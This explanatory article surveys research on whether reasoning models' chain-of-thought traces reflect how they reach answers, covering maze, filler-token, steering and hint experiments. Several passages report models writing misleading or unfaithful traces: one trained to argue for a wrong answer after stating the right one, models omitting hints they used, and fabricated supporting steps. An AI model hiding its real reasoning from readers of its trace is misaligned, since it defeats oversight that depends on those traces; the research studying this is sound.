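A blog post, *On Anthropomorphizing Token Traces*, calls it a fallacy to assume that traces are causally connected to the model's final output. Kambhampati and colleagues criticise a narrower assumption, that the *correctness or interpretability* of a trace has a strong correlation or causal connection with the answer. They can't deny every causal link, since they hold that the added text changes the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The post also says that longer prompts improve results simply by giving the model more computation, and attributes this view to the group. If that were the whole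 explanation, any text of the same length would work as well, but under the group's prompt-augmentation hypothesis, some additions work better than others. The post also suggests, as a personal view, that looking inside a language model's cognitive processes may be fundamentally impossible. Kambhampati's group doesn't share this pessimism, and exempts research into how traces help the model from its criticism.

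The maze experiments tested whether a model can learn to solve problems from examples with irrelevant traces. The researchers changed the *training data* and trained separate models on it. Quanta Magazine reports that the group replaced a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones without harming its performance, which a reader could easily mistake for editing a finished model's trace just before it answers. That edit would instead test whether the finished model makes causal use of the text.

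The argument is most often confused with that of *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* claimed that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses completely once puzzles become hard enough. Its main claim was about performance, while the position paper is about how to interpret intermediate tokens. Kambhampati does treat the collapse as an example of the inference horizon, and the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in Communications of the ACM that the Apple paper "echoes and amplifies" arguments Kambhampati had been making about reasoning traces for years.

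The claim that reasoning models collapse on hard puzzles and the claim that their traces shouldn't be read as thinking are independent. If a model solved every puzzle after writing pages of gibberish, that would refute the first claim and strengthen the second. If another model failed every hard puzzle but accurately recorded its mistaken steps, that would support the first claim and weaken the second. Bubeck's reply that newer models no longer collapse therefore addresses Apple's claim but doesn't affect the dispute over whether to call the traces thinking.

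Someone could accept the position paper's warning about traces while rejecting Kambhampati's theory of approximate retrieval and believing that reasoning models do reason. Kambhampati himself doubts that language models reason in the full sense.

| Claim | Does Kambhampati's group make it? |
|---|---|
| A readable trace is not enough to show how the model reached its answer | Yes |
| Correct answers can follow invalid traces | Yes |
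| Users should base their trust on verified answers, not on traces | Yes |
| Intermediate tokens don't improve accuracy | No |
| Reasoning models can't solve hard problems | No |
| No trace ever has a readable meaning | No, though some sentences suggest it |
| Tool calls have no meaning outside the model | No |
| Studying how traces help a model is pointless | No |
| Accuracy collapses on hard puzzles | No; this is Apple's claim |
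| Traces from the largest models usually lack meaning | Unclear |
| A valid trace that the model used would deserve the name "reasoning" | Unclear |
| Monitoring traces for safety has no value | Unclear; the group calls it unwise to depend on |

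## The case for describing traces as reasoning

Researchers who call traces reasoning are usually referring to steps visible in the text, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking a result against the question or dropping an approach that has failed. People call such steps reasoning when a mathematician writes them down, without first asking what happened in her brain. The best evidence for applying the word to models comes from experiments in which training on text with these steps made models better at solving problems.

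### Four problem-solving behaviours

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied four behaviours that they say expert human problem solvers share with successful language models:

- verification, or checking a result, for example by comparing it with the target;
- backtracking, or giving up an approach that isn't working and trying another;
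- subgoal setting, or breaking a problem into smaller steps;
- backward chaining, or working from the goal back to the starting point.

The group defined each behaviour by a passage's function in the trace. A passage counts as backtracking if it contradicts and replaces an earlier step, whether or not it contains "wait" or "hmm".

The researchers wanted to know why the same reinforcement learning improves some models much more than others. They used Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started with similarly low scores, but after identical training Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Even before training, all four behaviours appeared more often in Qwen's traces than in Llama's, according to labels from GPT-4o-mini.

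To test whether the behaviours explained the gap, the group fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 example traces and then repeated the reinforcement learning. When the examples included backtracking, Llama caught up with Qwen. When they contained empty traces, or placeholder tokens of matching length, Llama stayed at 30–35%, so extra text alone did not help. Llama did as well after training on examples that showed the behaviours but had only wrong solutions as it did after training on examples with correct ones. Gandhi and colleagues concluded that the behaviours matter more than the correctness of the solutions.

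People who call traces reasoning can cite this result because the kind of text in the examples made a large difference. Filler did nothing, while examples of backtracking roughly doubled Llama's final score. Critics can cite it too, because it shows that a model can learn just as much from wrong solutions as from right ones. That fits the maze experiments, in which models learned from traces that belonged to other problems. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that such models may need only a consistent pattern in their training data, whatever the pattern means.

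But a wrong solution can consist entirely of correct steps. In the game above, a failed trace might include "30 + 4 = 34, too high" and "30 + 3 = 33, too high". Both statements are true and relevant, whereas a trace from another problem has nothing to do with the numbers in the question. The Countdown result shows that a model can learn a useful procedure from failed attempts, but not that the meaning of the steps is irrelevant.

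Gandhi and colleagues also do not show that the trained model relies on its written checks. They call such behaviours a causal factor in improvement, but they changed the training examples, not the traces of a finished model. Later in its training, Qwen stopped writing remarks like "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. It may have kept checking without putting the checks into words, in which case it did not need the humanlike commentary.

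### The regular structure of R1's traces

Marjanović and colleagues studied the traces of a much larger model, R1, and found that they follow a consistent order. A trace opens by restating the problem and what R1 has to find. A long first cycle, which the researchers call the bloom, then breaks the problem down and reaches an interim answer. One or more "reconstruction" cycles reconsider that answer, often beginning with "wait" or "alternatively", and the trace closes with a final decision. In 400 annotated traces from four kinds of task, the opening and closing stages each stayed about the same length across tasks, and most of the variation in length came from the reconstructions.

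In one trace, R1 had to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit together. In the first cycle, the bloom, R1 treats the three as a block and gets 720, which is correct. It then tries fixing Pierre's seat and gets 240, which counts only the arrangements with Pierre in the middle of the three. It gets 240 again in the thirteenth cycle and 480 in the twentieth.

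Anyone who has done this kind of mathematics will recognise the problem of two methods that should agree but don't, though the repetition is less familiar. Marjanović and colleagues call it rumination, after the way cows chew food they have already swallowed. R1 often re-examines assumptions just after expressing confidence in them, and they conclude that these expressions don't faithfully monitor its progress as people monitor theirs. They also found that R1 plans as it works and rarely starts with a quick guess, whereas people often do.

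Some other models have similarly regular traces. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) describes a three-phase pattern: reading, analysis and planning come first, calculation peaks in the middle, and checking increases sharply just before the answer. Of the two newer models that Marjanović and colleagues examined, Qwen3 resembled R1, but OpenAI's gpt-oss had a very different pattern. A regular order makes it reasonable to describe traces in stages, but we would also expect that order from a model that had only learned the usual format of worked solutions. R1 could have learned such a format, since DeepSeek fine-tuned it on traces that the company had selected and rewritten.

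### Societies of thought

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai et al., 2026) argues that reasoning models do better because their traces simulate a conversation between different points of view. For 8,262 problems, the researchers collected responses from R1, QwQ-32B (another reasoning model) and several models without reasoning training. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to label the responses for conversational behaviours, such as asking and answering a question or setting two views against each other. After the researchers adjusted for length, passages of question and answer were about 35 percentage points more common in R1's traces than in the output of DeepSeek-V3, a model built on the same base.

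Gemini also divided each trace into "voices" and gave each one a personality and a field of expertise. It found seven in a trace about rewriting the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", including an inventive writer and a stickler for the original meaning. To check this method, Kim and colleagues gave Gemini transcripts of real debates without the speakers' names. Gemini assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. These results show that Gemini can separate the voices of real speakers, but they can't show that one model's trace contains several voices in any sense beyond style.

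Besides labelling, the group ran two sets of experiments. The first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. The researchers picked a feature that responds to expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while a smaller model trained on R1's output played Countdown. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and conversational behaviour also increased. Strengthening randomly chosen features helped much less.

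This is strong evidence that something connected with expressions of surprise can affect the answer, but weaker evidence that the conversation itself improves accuracy. When the researchers pushed the same feature in the opposite direction, all four conversational behaviours became rarer, but accuracy fell only to 23.8%. The researchers themselves estimate that more than three quarters of the improvement did not come through behaviours such as verification and subgoal setting. Changing a network's internal activity at every token can also affect the answer in ways that don't show in the text.

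In the second set, Kim and colleagues trained small models on Countdown and rewarded only accuracy and format, yet questions and conflicts between views still became more frequent. The researchers also fine-tuned some models on dialogues and others on monologues before reinforcement learning, using the same problems and correct answers for both. After 40 training steps, the Qwen model fine-tuned on dialogues scored about 38% and the one fine-tuned on monologues 28%. For Llama, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and about 18%. A Qwen model with neither kind of fine-tuning eventually caught up with the dialogue model, so for Qwen the dialogues mainly made learning faster.

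Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discussion. Their title is bolder, but their training results support a more modest claim that dialogue is a good format for small models to learn from.

### What labelling can establish

Kambhampati and colleagues object that studies like these read a story into the text. They describe the analyses of R1's traces as "qualitative and suggestible" and compare them to judging software by counting its lines of code. In their view, neither *Thoughtology* nor the work on societies of thought shows a direct connection between the narrative in a trace and the final result.

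The objection works well against labelling. If Gemini finds a "critical verifier" in a trace, the passage reads like the words of a critical verifier, but the network may have reached the answer some other way. More accurate labels wouldn't change this. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted 277,534 steps into 17 categories drawn from logic, education and psychology. Their automatic labels agreed well with those of human experts overall, though less well for rare kinds of reflection. They still present the categories as "descriptive templates", not as claims about a model's internal mechanisms.

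The steering and training experiments are harder to dismiss because the researchers changed something and measured the effect on accuracy. In its reply, Kambhampati's group describes Kim and colleagues' work as another analysis by a labelling model and does not discuss these experiments. The group could answer that a feature for "Oh!" may simply produce more helpful prompt augmentations. Testing whether the model causally uses particular passages, including the reflective phrases, could help decide between the two explanations.

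### "Like a human would"

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI makes a stronger claim than any of these academic researchers. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine asked him whether the unit distance proof had depended on anything outside the model's trace, such as the proof-checking program Lean. He replied, "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," and added that people don't use Lean when they reason.

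The part of this claim about tools is important because Kambhampati credits much of the success of current AI systems to ordinary software that checks their output. If a model found a new proof without such software, no outside program could have caught its mistakes along the way.

The claim that the traces are humanlike has less public support. Bubeck could publicly point only to a rewritten summary of the chain of thought, and any humanlike order in it could have come from the rewriting. Bubeck may know more from raw traces inside the company, but outsiders can't check those.

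The proof itself is better evidence than the summary. Quanta Magazine describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that logically follow from each other, and a correct proof consists of such steps. Someone who uses the word in this sense can fairly say that the model produced reasoning, although those steps are in the answer rather than the hidden trace.

### Unreliable reports by people

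Another defence is that people's accounts of their own thinking are unreliable too. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't say what caused their choices. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. They said they had chosen on quality, and almost all of them denied that the position had mattered.

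*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cautiously compares language models with people. It describes the story people consciously experience as a simplified summary of a more complex process, but warns against treating models as human. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) makes a similar comparison and points out that a model asked for an explanation produces probable text without access to the causes it describes.

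An unfaithful trace doesn't prove that a model isn't reasoning, just as shoppers' wrong explanations for choosing a pair of stockings don't prove that they weren't thinking. This is a good reply to the claim that unfaithful traces show reasoning models to be frauds, but it does little against the narrower argument from Kambhampati's group about how to read traces. If people's explanations are often wrong, that is a reason to be careful with both their explanations and models' traces.

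K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion applied to only some reports, depending on when and how a researcher asks for them. People who explain a choice afterwards have to reconstruct their reasons, and may invent them. But those who think aloud, saying whatever comes to mind *during* a task, can often report what they are attending to, although they still can't observe the processes that brought it to mind. Researchers use recordings of people thinking aloud to infer how they solved a problem.

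Thinking aloud seems to disturb people's thinking very little. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, a relative of Countdown in which the target is always 24. They solved 49% of the problems, while people who weren't asked to think aloud solved 53%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The think-aloud group also took about seven seconds longer, but the same problems were hard for both groups.

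### Traces compared with thinking aloud

A trace resembles thinking aloud in style, and the model generates it before the final answer. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) sorted steps using a scheme that teachers use to classify kinds of thinking. Evaluation made up 18.8% of the steps in traces but only 5.4% of those in the written solutions that followed, which mostly recalled facts and applied methods. These solutions, and summaries of traces such as OpenAI's, are more like explanations given afterward.

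However, a trace that comes before the written answer can still be a rationalisation if the model is already committed to that answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites a case from Anthropic's study of the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model made up plausible steps to support an answer it had been given, and the text alone gave no sign of this.

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between traces and human reasoning. It uses 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud about 30 problems and 450 traces by 15 models on the same problems. GPT-4.1 labelled both sets for 28 elements of reasoning, such as logical consistency and backtracking. The models' traces contained nearly all of these elements, which supports describing them in the same terms as human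 reasoning.

The main differences were in how people and models kept track of their own progress. People who got a problem wrong tended to become incoherent and to talk more about what they did and didn't know, while models' wrong traces stayed highly coherent. Some of this gap may come from comparing speech with writing, since even people who solve a problem ramble when they talk. But it matters to anyone who judges an answer by its trace, because confusion in a person's account is a useful warning that a model's trace may not provide. The elements also predicted correct answers better in people than in models.

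Li and colleagues used their vocabulary to tell models to follow the order of steps they had found in successful traces. This improved the strongest models by 9.7 percentage points on loosely defined problems, but made weaker models worse. The improvement is a reason to take the description seriously, but it doesn't show that the models work as people do, since Kambhampati's group could count the instruction as one more helpful addition to the prompt.

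Models do less well when researchers ask them to imitate people thinking aloud. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) had a model continue the spoken remarks of students using a tutoring program, and compared its versions with what the students said. The subtitle describes the imitations as "Overly Coherent, Verbose, and Confident". Some of the behaviours that Gandhi and colleagues take from human experts are also uncommon among ordinary people. Only 9% of the Game of 24 attempts that Wurgaft and colleagues analysed included a subgoal. Other likenesses are looser, such as the weak correlation between trace length and human response times that *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports.

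Thinking aloud also serves a different function for a person than a trace does for a model. The people in the Game of 24 study did about as well without the instruction to talk, so their speech was largely a by-product of their thinking. Reasoning models, however, usually do much better with intermediate tokens. In this respect, a trace is more like the figures a person writes down because she can't hold them all in memory than like what she says while calculating in her head.

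## A third view: the tokens store working state and do not narrate it

A trace could be essential to an answer and still be a poor account of how the model reached it. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) build a general view of reasoning models on this possibility in *State over Tokens*. They agree with Kambhampati's group that readers shouldn't treat a trace as an explanation, but they think critics have mostly said what the tokens are not. They propose that the tokens are state, which in computing means the stored information a process needs to continue.

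### The whiteboard

Levy and colleagues imagine a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds she loses all memory of what she has done since she came in. In each interval she can read the board and add one word. She would probably write down intermediate results. But she might also do several sums in her head and write only the last result, or use abbreviations that nobody else understands, so a visitor could see that she needed the board and still misread it.

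In the analogy, the person is the model, the words are tokens, and the ten seconds are the limited computation of one forward pass. Levy and colleagues write the process as an update rule:

S₀ = the user's input

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

M is the model, including the sampling of a token, and ⊕ adds the new token to the end of the sequence.

In practice, a program stores the numbers that the attention mechanism has already computed for earlier tokens, so that it doesn't have to run the whole text through the network again for every new token. Attention is the part of each layer that lets one position in the text draw on others, and the store is called the key-value cache. The program could delete the cache and compute the same numbers again from the tokens, so the cache saves time but isn't a second memory with information of its own.

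Levy and colleagues therefore object to the word "scratchpad", because people use paper to supplement their memory, while a model has only the text to carry information from one pass to the next. This is correct about information, but the whiteboard analogy is incomplete. The forgetful person gets back only her words, whereas a later pass can use whatever the network computed at each earlier position, whether the program cached those numbers or computed them again.

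### Catalan numbers

To show that stored results can be necessary without explaining anything, Levy and colleagues use a much simpler program. It computes the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and answer various counting problems. Each number depends on all the earlier ones:

C₀ = 1, and Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀

The program adds each number to its input and runs again. By the last step the input contains 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, and the program computes

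1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

This program needs all five stored numbers, but the list doesn't include its multiplications and additions. A different program could multiply the latest number, 14, by 18 and divide by 6, which also gives 42. The same method, with other numbers in place of 18 and 6, produces the rest of the sequence, so nobody could tell from the list which program had written it.

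Levy and colleagues then change the program in two ways. In one version, the program computes two numbers at a time and writes down only the second, so the list is 1, 5, 42. (Their paper prints 1, 2, 5, which doesn't match its description.) Half of the intermediate results are missing, but the answer is still right.

In the other version, the program adds ten to every number before storing it. The list becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. At each step the program subtracts ten from the stored numbers, applies the formula and adds ten to the result. At the end it subtracts ten from 52 and reports 42. The shifted list works as well as the original, but a reader who saw the 24 and assumed the program was calculating with 24 would be wrong, because it was calculating with 14.

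A programmer would have to choose the shift by ten, and it is less obvious that a language model would develop such a code. Levy and colleagues suggest that a sentence like "I need to reconsider this approach" might encode something unrelated to reconsidering, but they don't show this in a real model.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, used an unusual reward to train the open model Qwen3-235B to answer correctly while its trace misled a base model that read it. Qwen learned to state the right answer early, write "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong one. According to the researchers, the trained model used the cue word to retrieve the first answer. The word had acquired a private function, but only because the reward favoured misleading traces.

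Levy and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that a model trained on an enormous amount of human text tends to use words as people do, since a private code would go against that training. The working state would then be readable. Their statement that reasoning tokens "are not a faithful explanation" is therefore too strong. The evidence they cite shows that traces aren't *reliably* faithful, which is how they put it elsewhere.

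### What generated tokens add

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, supports the idea that the tokens store working state. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks built from layers of attention. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can do a lot of work in parallel but only a limited number of steps that depend on one another.

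Theorists compare a single pass to a circuit of simple logic gates, including gates that take a majority vote. The class TC⁰ contains the problems such circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a reasonable number of gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) report in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that essentially all known results place transformers without intermediate tokens inside this class.

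Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a model must find it after a long list of rearrangements. Most theorists believe that no transformer of fixed depth can do this in one pass for lists of every length. But if the model writes down the ball's position after each move, the next pass needs only that position and the next move.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the benefit depends on the number of intermediate tokens. The second row of the table includes a later, tighter result that Kolaitis and Sengupta report. The input length is n.

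| Number of intermediate tokens | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Any problem that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each generated token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved in one step. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the past moves, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote. The trace is a log of changes that the computation needs in order to continue.

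These theorems have limits. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, and Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed the question as open in August 2026. The theorems also show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training finds them. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) makes the same distinction and points out that a trained model may ignore its trace.

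Experiments with trained models give this view some support. *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026) used tasks that combine recalling facts with tracking a changing state. Reasoning-trained versions of the models did much better than versions trained only to follow instructions, which the paper calls consistent with State over Tokens. The result is equally consistent with the view that traces narrate reasoning, since a person who wrote down each step would also do better.

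The theory explains, without assuming that the model thinks, why generated tokens can help, but it does not address whether a reader can understand them. A model could write the ball's position as "3", "blue" or "however", as long as later passes used the same code.

### Dots in place of words

Wei and colleagues tried a row of dots in 2022, but it didn't help their models. Similar filler didn't help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 in later tests either.

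Theory partly explains this. Every filler token is a dot, fixed in advance, so the text carries no result from one pass to the next. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) describes such tokens as allowing "wider" parallel computation, whereas a chain of thought allows deeper computation. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) that idealised transformers with any polynomial number of filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Filler should therefore not help with a long series of cup moves, but it could help with a problem that splits into many independent parts.

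*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested a problem of the second kind. Given a list of numbers such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, a model must determine whether any three sum to a multiple of ten in each digit place. The last three do, because their first digits sum to 10 and so do their second digits. In principle, each dot can handle one pair of numbers, and a later layer can check whether a third number completes the triple. A small transformer trained with dots reached 100% accuracy, while one trained to answer immediately failed on the longer lists.

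To learn to use the dots, however, the model also had to train on written solutions that showed a method it could carry out in parallel, in this case listing the sums of all pairs. It didn't learn to use the dots when the written solutions adapted to each problem, with later steps depending on earlier ones.

Larger models now benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two large open models with filler between the question and the answer. On small systems of equations, the filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Filler placed before the question didn't help.

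The researchers also used the logit lens, which translates a network's internal activity at a given layer into its highest-scoring tokens. On questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, the first number tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually there but the sum was missing.

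Brauer and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek V3 used this hidden working by copying the cached values at 100 dots from its run on one question into its run on another. The first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the candidates, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The dots were the same in both runs, so only the cached values could have made the difference.

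This is compatible with the update rule, because a program could recompute those values from the question and the dots. But it doesn't fit the whiteboard analogy, since a row of dots wouldn't help the forgetful person. Levy and colleagues do mention that each extra token adds a little capacity regardless of its content. Filler shows that the added capacity can be large on some tasks, and that the working state may be in the network's activity rather than in anything a reader could decode from the text alone.

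Other models benefit much less. Baherwani and colleagues had 13 models answer arithmetic questions immediately after counting from 1 to 100. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplying four-digit numbers, while GLM-5 showed no significant improvement. In one test with Qwen3-235B, some of the benefit survived when the researchers stopped the filler tokens from attending to the question. That remaining benefit can't have come from computation on the problem at the filler tokens. It may have come from changes in the positions of other tokens or in how the model distributed its attention. The gains from counting were also small compared with those from written steps.

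One comparison by Brauer and colleagues supports taking written steps at face value. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its working for the equations, each intermediate value appeared in the network just before the place where the model wrote it. When it wrote filler dots instead, the values were spread across the dots in roughly the order in which a single pass would compute them. The written numbers therefore matched values inside the model, at least on this task, for which the researchers had supplied examples in a fixed format.

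### Vectors in place of tokens

A model can also work through intermediate steps without tokens. Each pass through the network produces a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, which the model normally uses to choose a single token. DeepSeek V3 chooses from about 129,000 tokens, so each choice conveys at most about 17 bits of information. Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", instead feeds the vector itself into the next pass.

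*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) proves that models that write tokens and models that pass vectors can each do some things better than the other. For example, adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions, which can be done in three rounds: four additions, then two, then one. In Xu and Sato's construction, a model that passes vectors needs a number of steps proportional to the rounds, because a large enough vector can hold several results at once. A model that writes tokens needs a number proportional to the additions. But it has an advantage on problems where random sampling helps, such as estimating how many solutions a puzzle has, because it samples each token at random and can try different possibilities. The vector models in the comparison are deterministic.

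Models can also reason in a form between words and vectors. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains models to reason in a set of abstract tokens that have no meaning in any human language. Its premise is that a model can learn to store information in a small number of extra positions.

These methods support the claim by Kambhampati's group that useful intermediate steps need not be readable. They provide little evidence about models that write these steps in words, because a model trained to pass vectors instead has no intermediate sentences whose meaning it could use.

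### Hints that the trace leaves out

Missing steps, like those in the Catalan program that wrote down every second number, are hard to detect in a language model because nobody knows what the full list would be. Researchers can get around this by adding something to the prompt that they know affects the answer, then checking whether the trace mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with hints. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary, the models often mentioned the hints they had relied on less than 20% of the time, though the rate was much higher in some settings.

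This is good evidence that traces are incomplete. A reader would often have found a plausible account of the answer that left out one of its causes. Such omissions are a problem for anyone who expects a trace to narrate the model's reasoning, but State over Tokens easily accommodates them. The hint is part of S₀, the user's input, so every later pass can read it there and the model doesn't need to copy it into the trace.

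Following a hint takes little computation, so the result doesn't show that the rest of the trace is useless or that models can leave out anything they like. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that models find it much harder to hide their reasoning on tasks they can't do without writing out steps. The theory of generated tokens supports this, although it allows for the model writing those steps in a code.

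### What each view predicts

All three views can explain why traces improve answers. On the narration view, the text describes the steps of the model's reasoning. On the stored-state view, it holds information that later forward passes use. On the prompt-augmentation hypothesis, it is any text that makes a correct answer more likely. The views differ on what should happen when researchers interfere with a trace or change the problem.

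Boman proposes giving a model the same question with no trace, its own trace, a correct trace, a slightly corrupted one, and an irrelevant one of the same length. These tests apply to a finished model, whereas Valmeekam and colleagues changed their training data.

The views overlap, so their predictions do too. If a model stores its state in ordinary language, most results will look the same as if it were narrating. The prompt augmentation hypothesis is also compatible with meaningful traces, so the table uses a stronger version in which the meaning of the text doesn't matter. The stored-state view's predictions are also hard to specify, since they depend on what the model stores and in what code.

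Suppose a model working on the pen problem wrote 58 to store the value 48. If someone changed that 58 to 68, the model would answer 49, just as an ordinary model would if someone changed its 48 to 58. An answer that changes with the edit is strong evidence that the model uses the trace, but a reader would still have to check that the number means what it appears to mean.

| Test | Narration | Stored state | Prompt augmentation |
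|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model on traces swapped between problems | Accuracy falls, because the steps have nothing to do with the question | Accuracy falls most on problems that need many dependent steps, and little where one pass is enough | Accuracy can hold up if the traces have a consistent pattern |
| Edit one step before the answer | The answer changes to match, or the model notices the mistake and corrects it | The answer changes if later passes use that step, in a way that depends on the model's code | Accuracy may change, but the answer has no reason to follow the meaning of the edit |
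| Remove reflective markers such as "wait" | The model misses more errors, unless it expresses its doubts in other words | Accuracy falls only if later passes use the markers, whatever they mean to a reader | Accuracy falls if the markers were useful cues, and other tokens could replace them |
| Make the problem harder | The trace gets longer, as a person would think for longer | The trace gets longer if there are more intermediate results to store, even if people find the problem easy | Length depends on what helped in training, and may not follow difficulty on unfamiliar problems |

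## Does the answer depend on what the trace says?

If traces help because of what they mean, a model trained on swapped traces should do much worse than one trained on correct traces. Kambhampati's group tested this in its maze experiments, and the result has become the group's best-known evidence. Valmeekam and colleagues published it in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2026.

### Mazes with checkable traces

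Each maze is a 30 by 30 grid of cells, each either open or a wall. The model receives the positions of the walls, the start and the goal, and has to write a path from start to goal. Any legal path counts as correct, even if it isn't the shortest.

The correct traces record the work of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells that it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells that it has finished with. It repeats three steps:

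1. It picks the cell on the open list with the lowest value of f = g + h. Here g is the number of moves from the start to that cell, and h is the distance from the cell to the goal if there were no walls.
2. It moves that cell to the closed list. If the cell is the goal, it works back along the path and stops.
3. Otherwise it adds the cell's open neighbours to the open list.

A cell that is 5 moves from the start, and 3 columns and 4 rows from the goal, has g = 5 and h = 3 + 4 = 7, so f = 5 + 7 = 12. The trace has one line for each cell that A* adds to either list, with the cell's coordinates, g and h.

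Valmeekam and colleagues trained models of about 380 million parameters from random starting values, with no English text in the training data. Each model trained on 500,000 mazes with correct answers. One model trained without traces, another with the correct A* traces, and a third with swapped traces, each a well-formed record of a search through a different maze.

The checker replays a model's trace from the top and keeps its own open and closed lists. It rejects the trace if even one line is malformed, takes the search into a wall, or closes a cell that was never on the open list. It also rejects a trace that leads to a different path from the one the model gives as its answer.

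The training mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. The table gives the percentage of test mazes that each model solved.

| Test mazes | Answers only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson's algorithm, as in training | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Kruskal's algorithm, also without loops | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| Depth-first search, with long corridors and no loops | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
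| Drunkard's walk, with open caves and loops | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Walls placed at random | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The model that learned from swapped traces never produced a valid trace, yet it matched or beat the model that learned from correct ones on almost every kind of maze. The gap was wider for a second pair of models, trained on mazes with randomly placed walls. On new mazes of that kind, the model with swapped traces solved 89.1% and the model with correct traces 56.2%. In caves, which neither had seen, they solved 95.4% and 62.1% respectively. In a repeat with different starting values, the model with swapped traces again did better, by 86.8% to 64.9%. But the paper doesn't report a score for a model trained on these mazes with answers only, so we can't tell how much the swapped traces helped there.

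The improvement from 10.0% to 83.3% on Wilson mazes is the hardest result to explain if traces work only by recording reasoning, because a search through another maze contains nothing about the maze the model has to solve. The swapped trace may help by giving the network thousands of extra positions at which to work on the problem, much as rows of dots helped small transformers find three numbers with the right sum. Training a model on rows of dots as long as the swapped traces would test this.

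Maze models trained only on correct traces also sometimes reached a right answer after an invalid trace. This was rare on familiar mazes, where 97.7% of the Wilson model's correct answers followed valid traces. It was more common when Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 mazes whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens and tested it on mazes that needed more. Accuracy fell from 67.8% within the training range to 16.2% on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and the share of correct answers with valid traces fell from 87.9% to 51.8%. The researchers concluded that the model had learned the style of the algorithm without its mechanism.

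### Mixing correct and swapped traces

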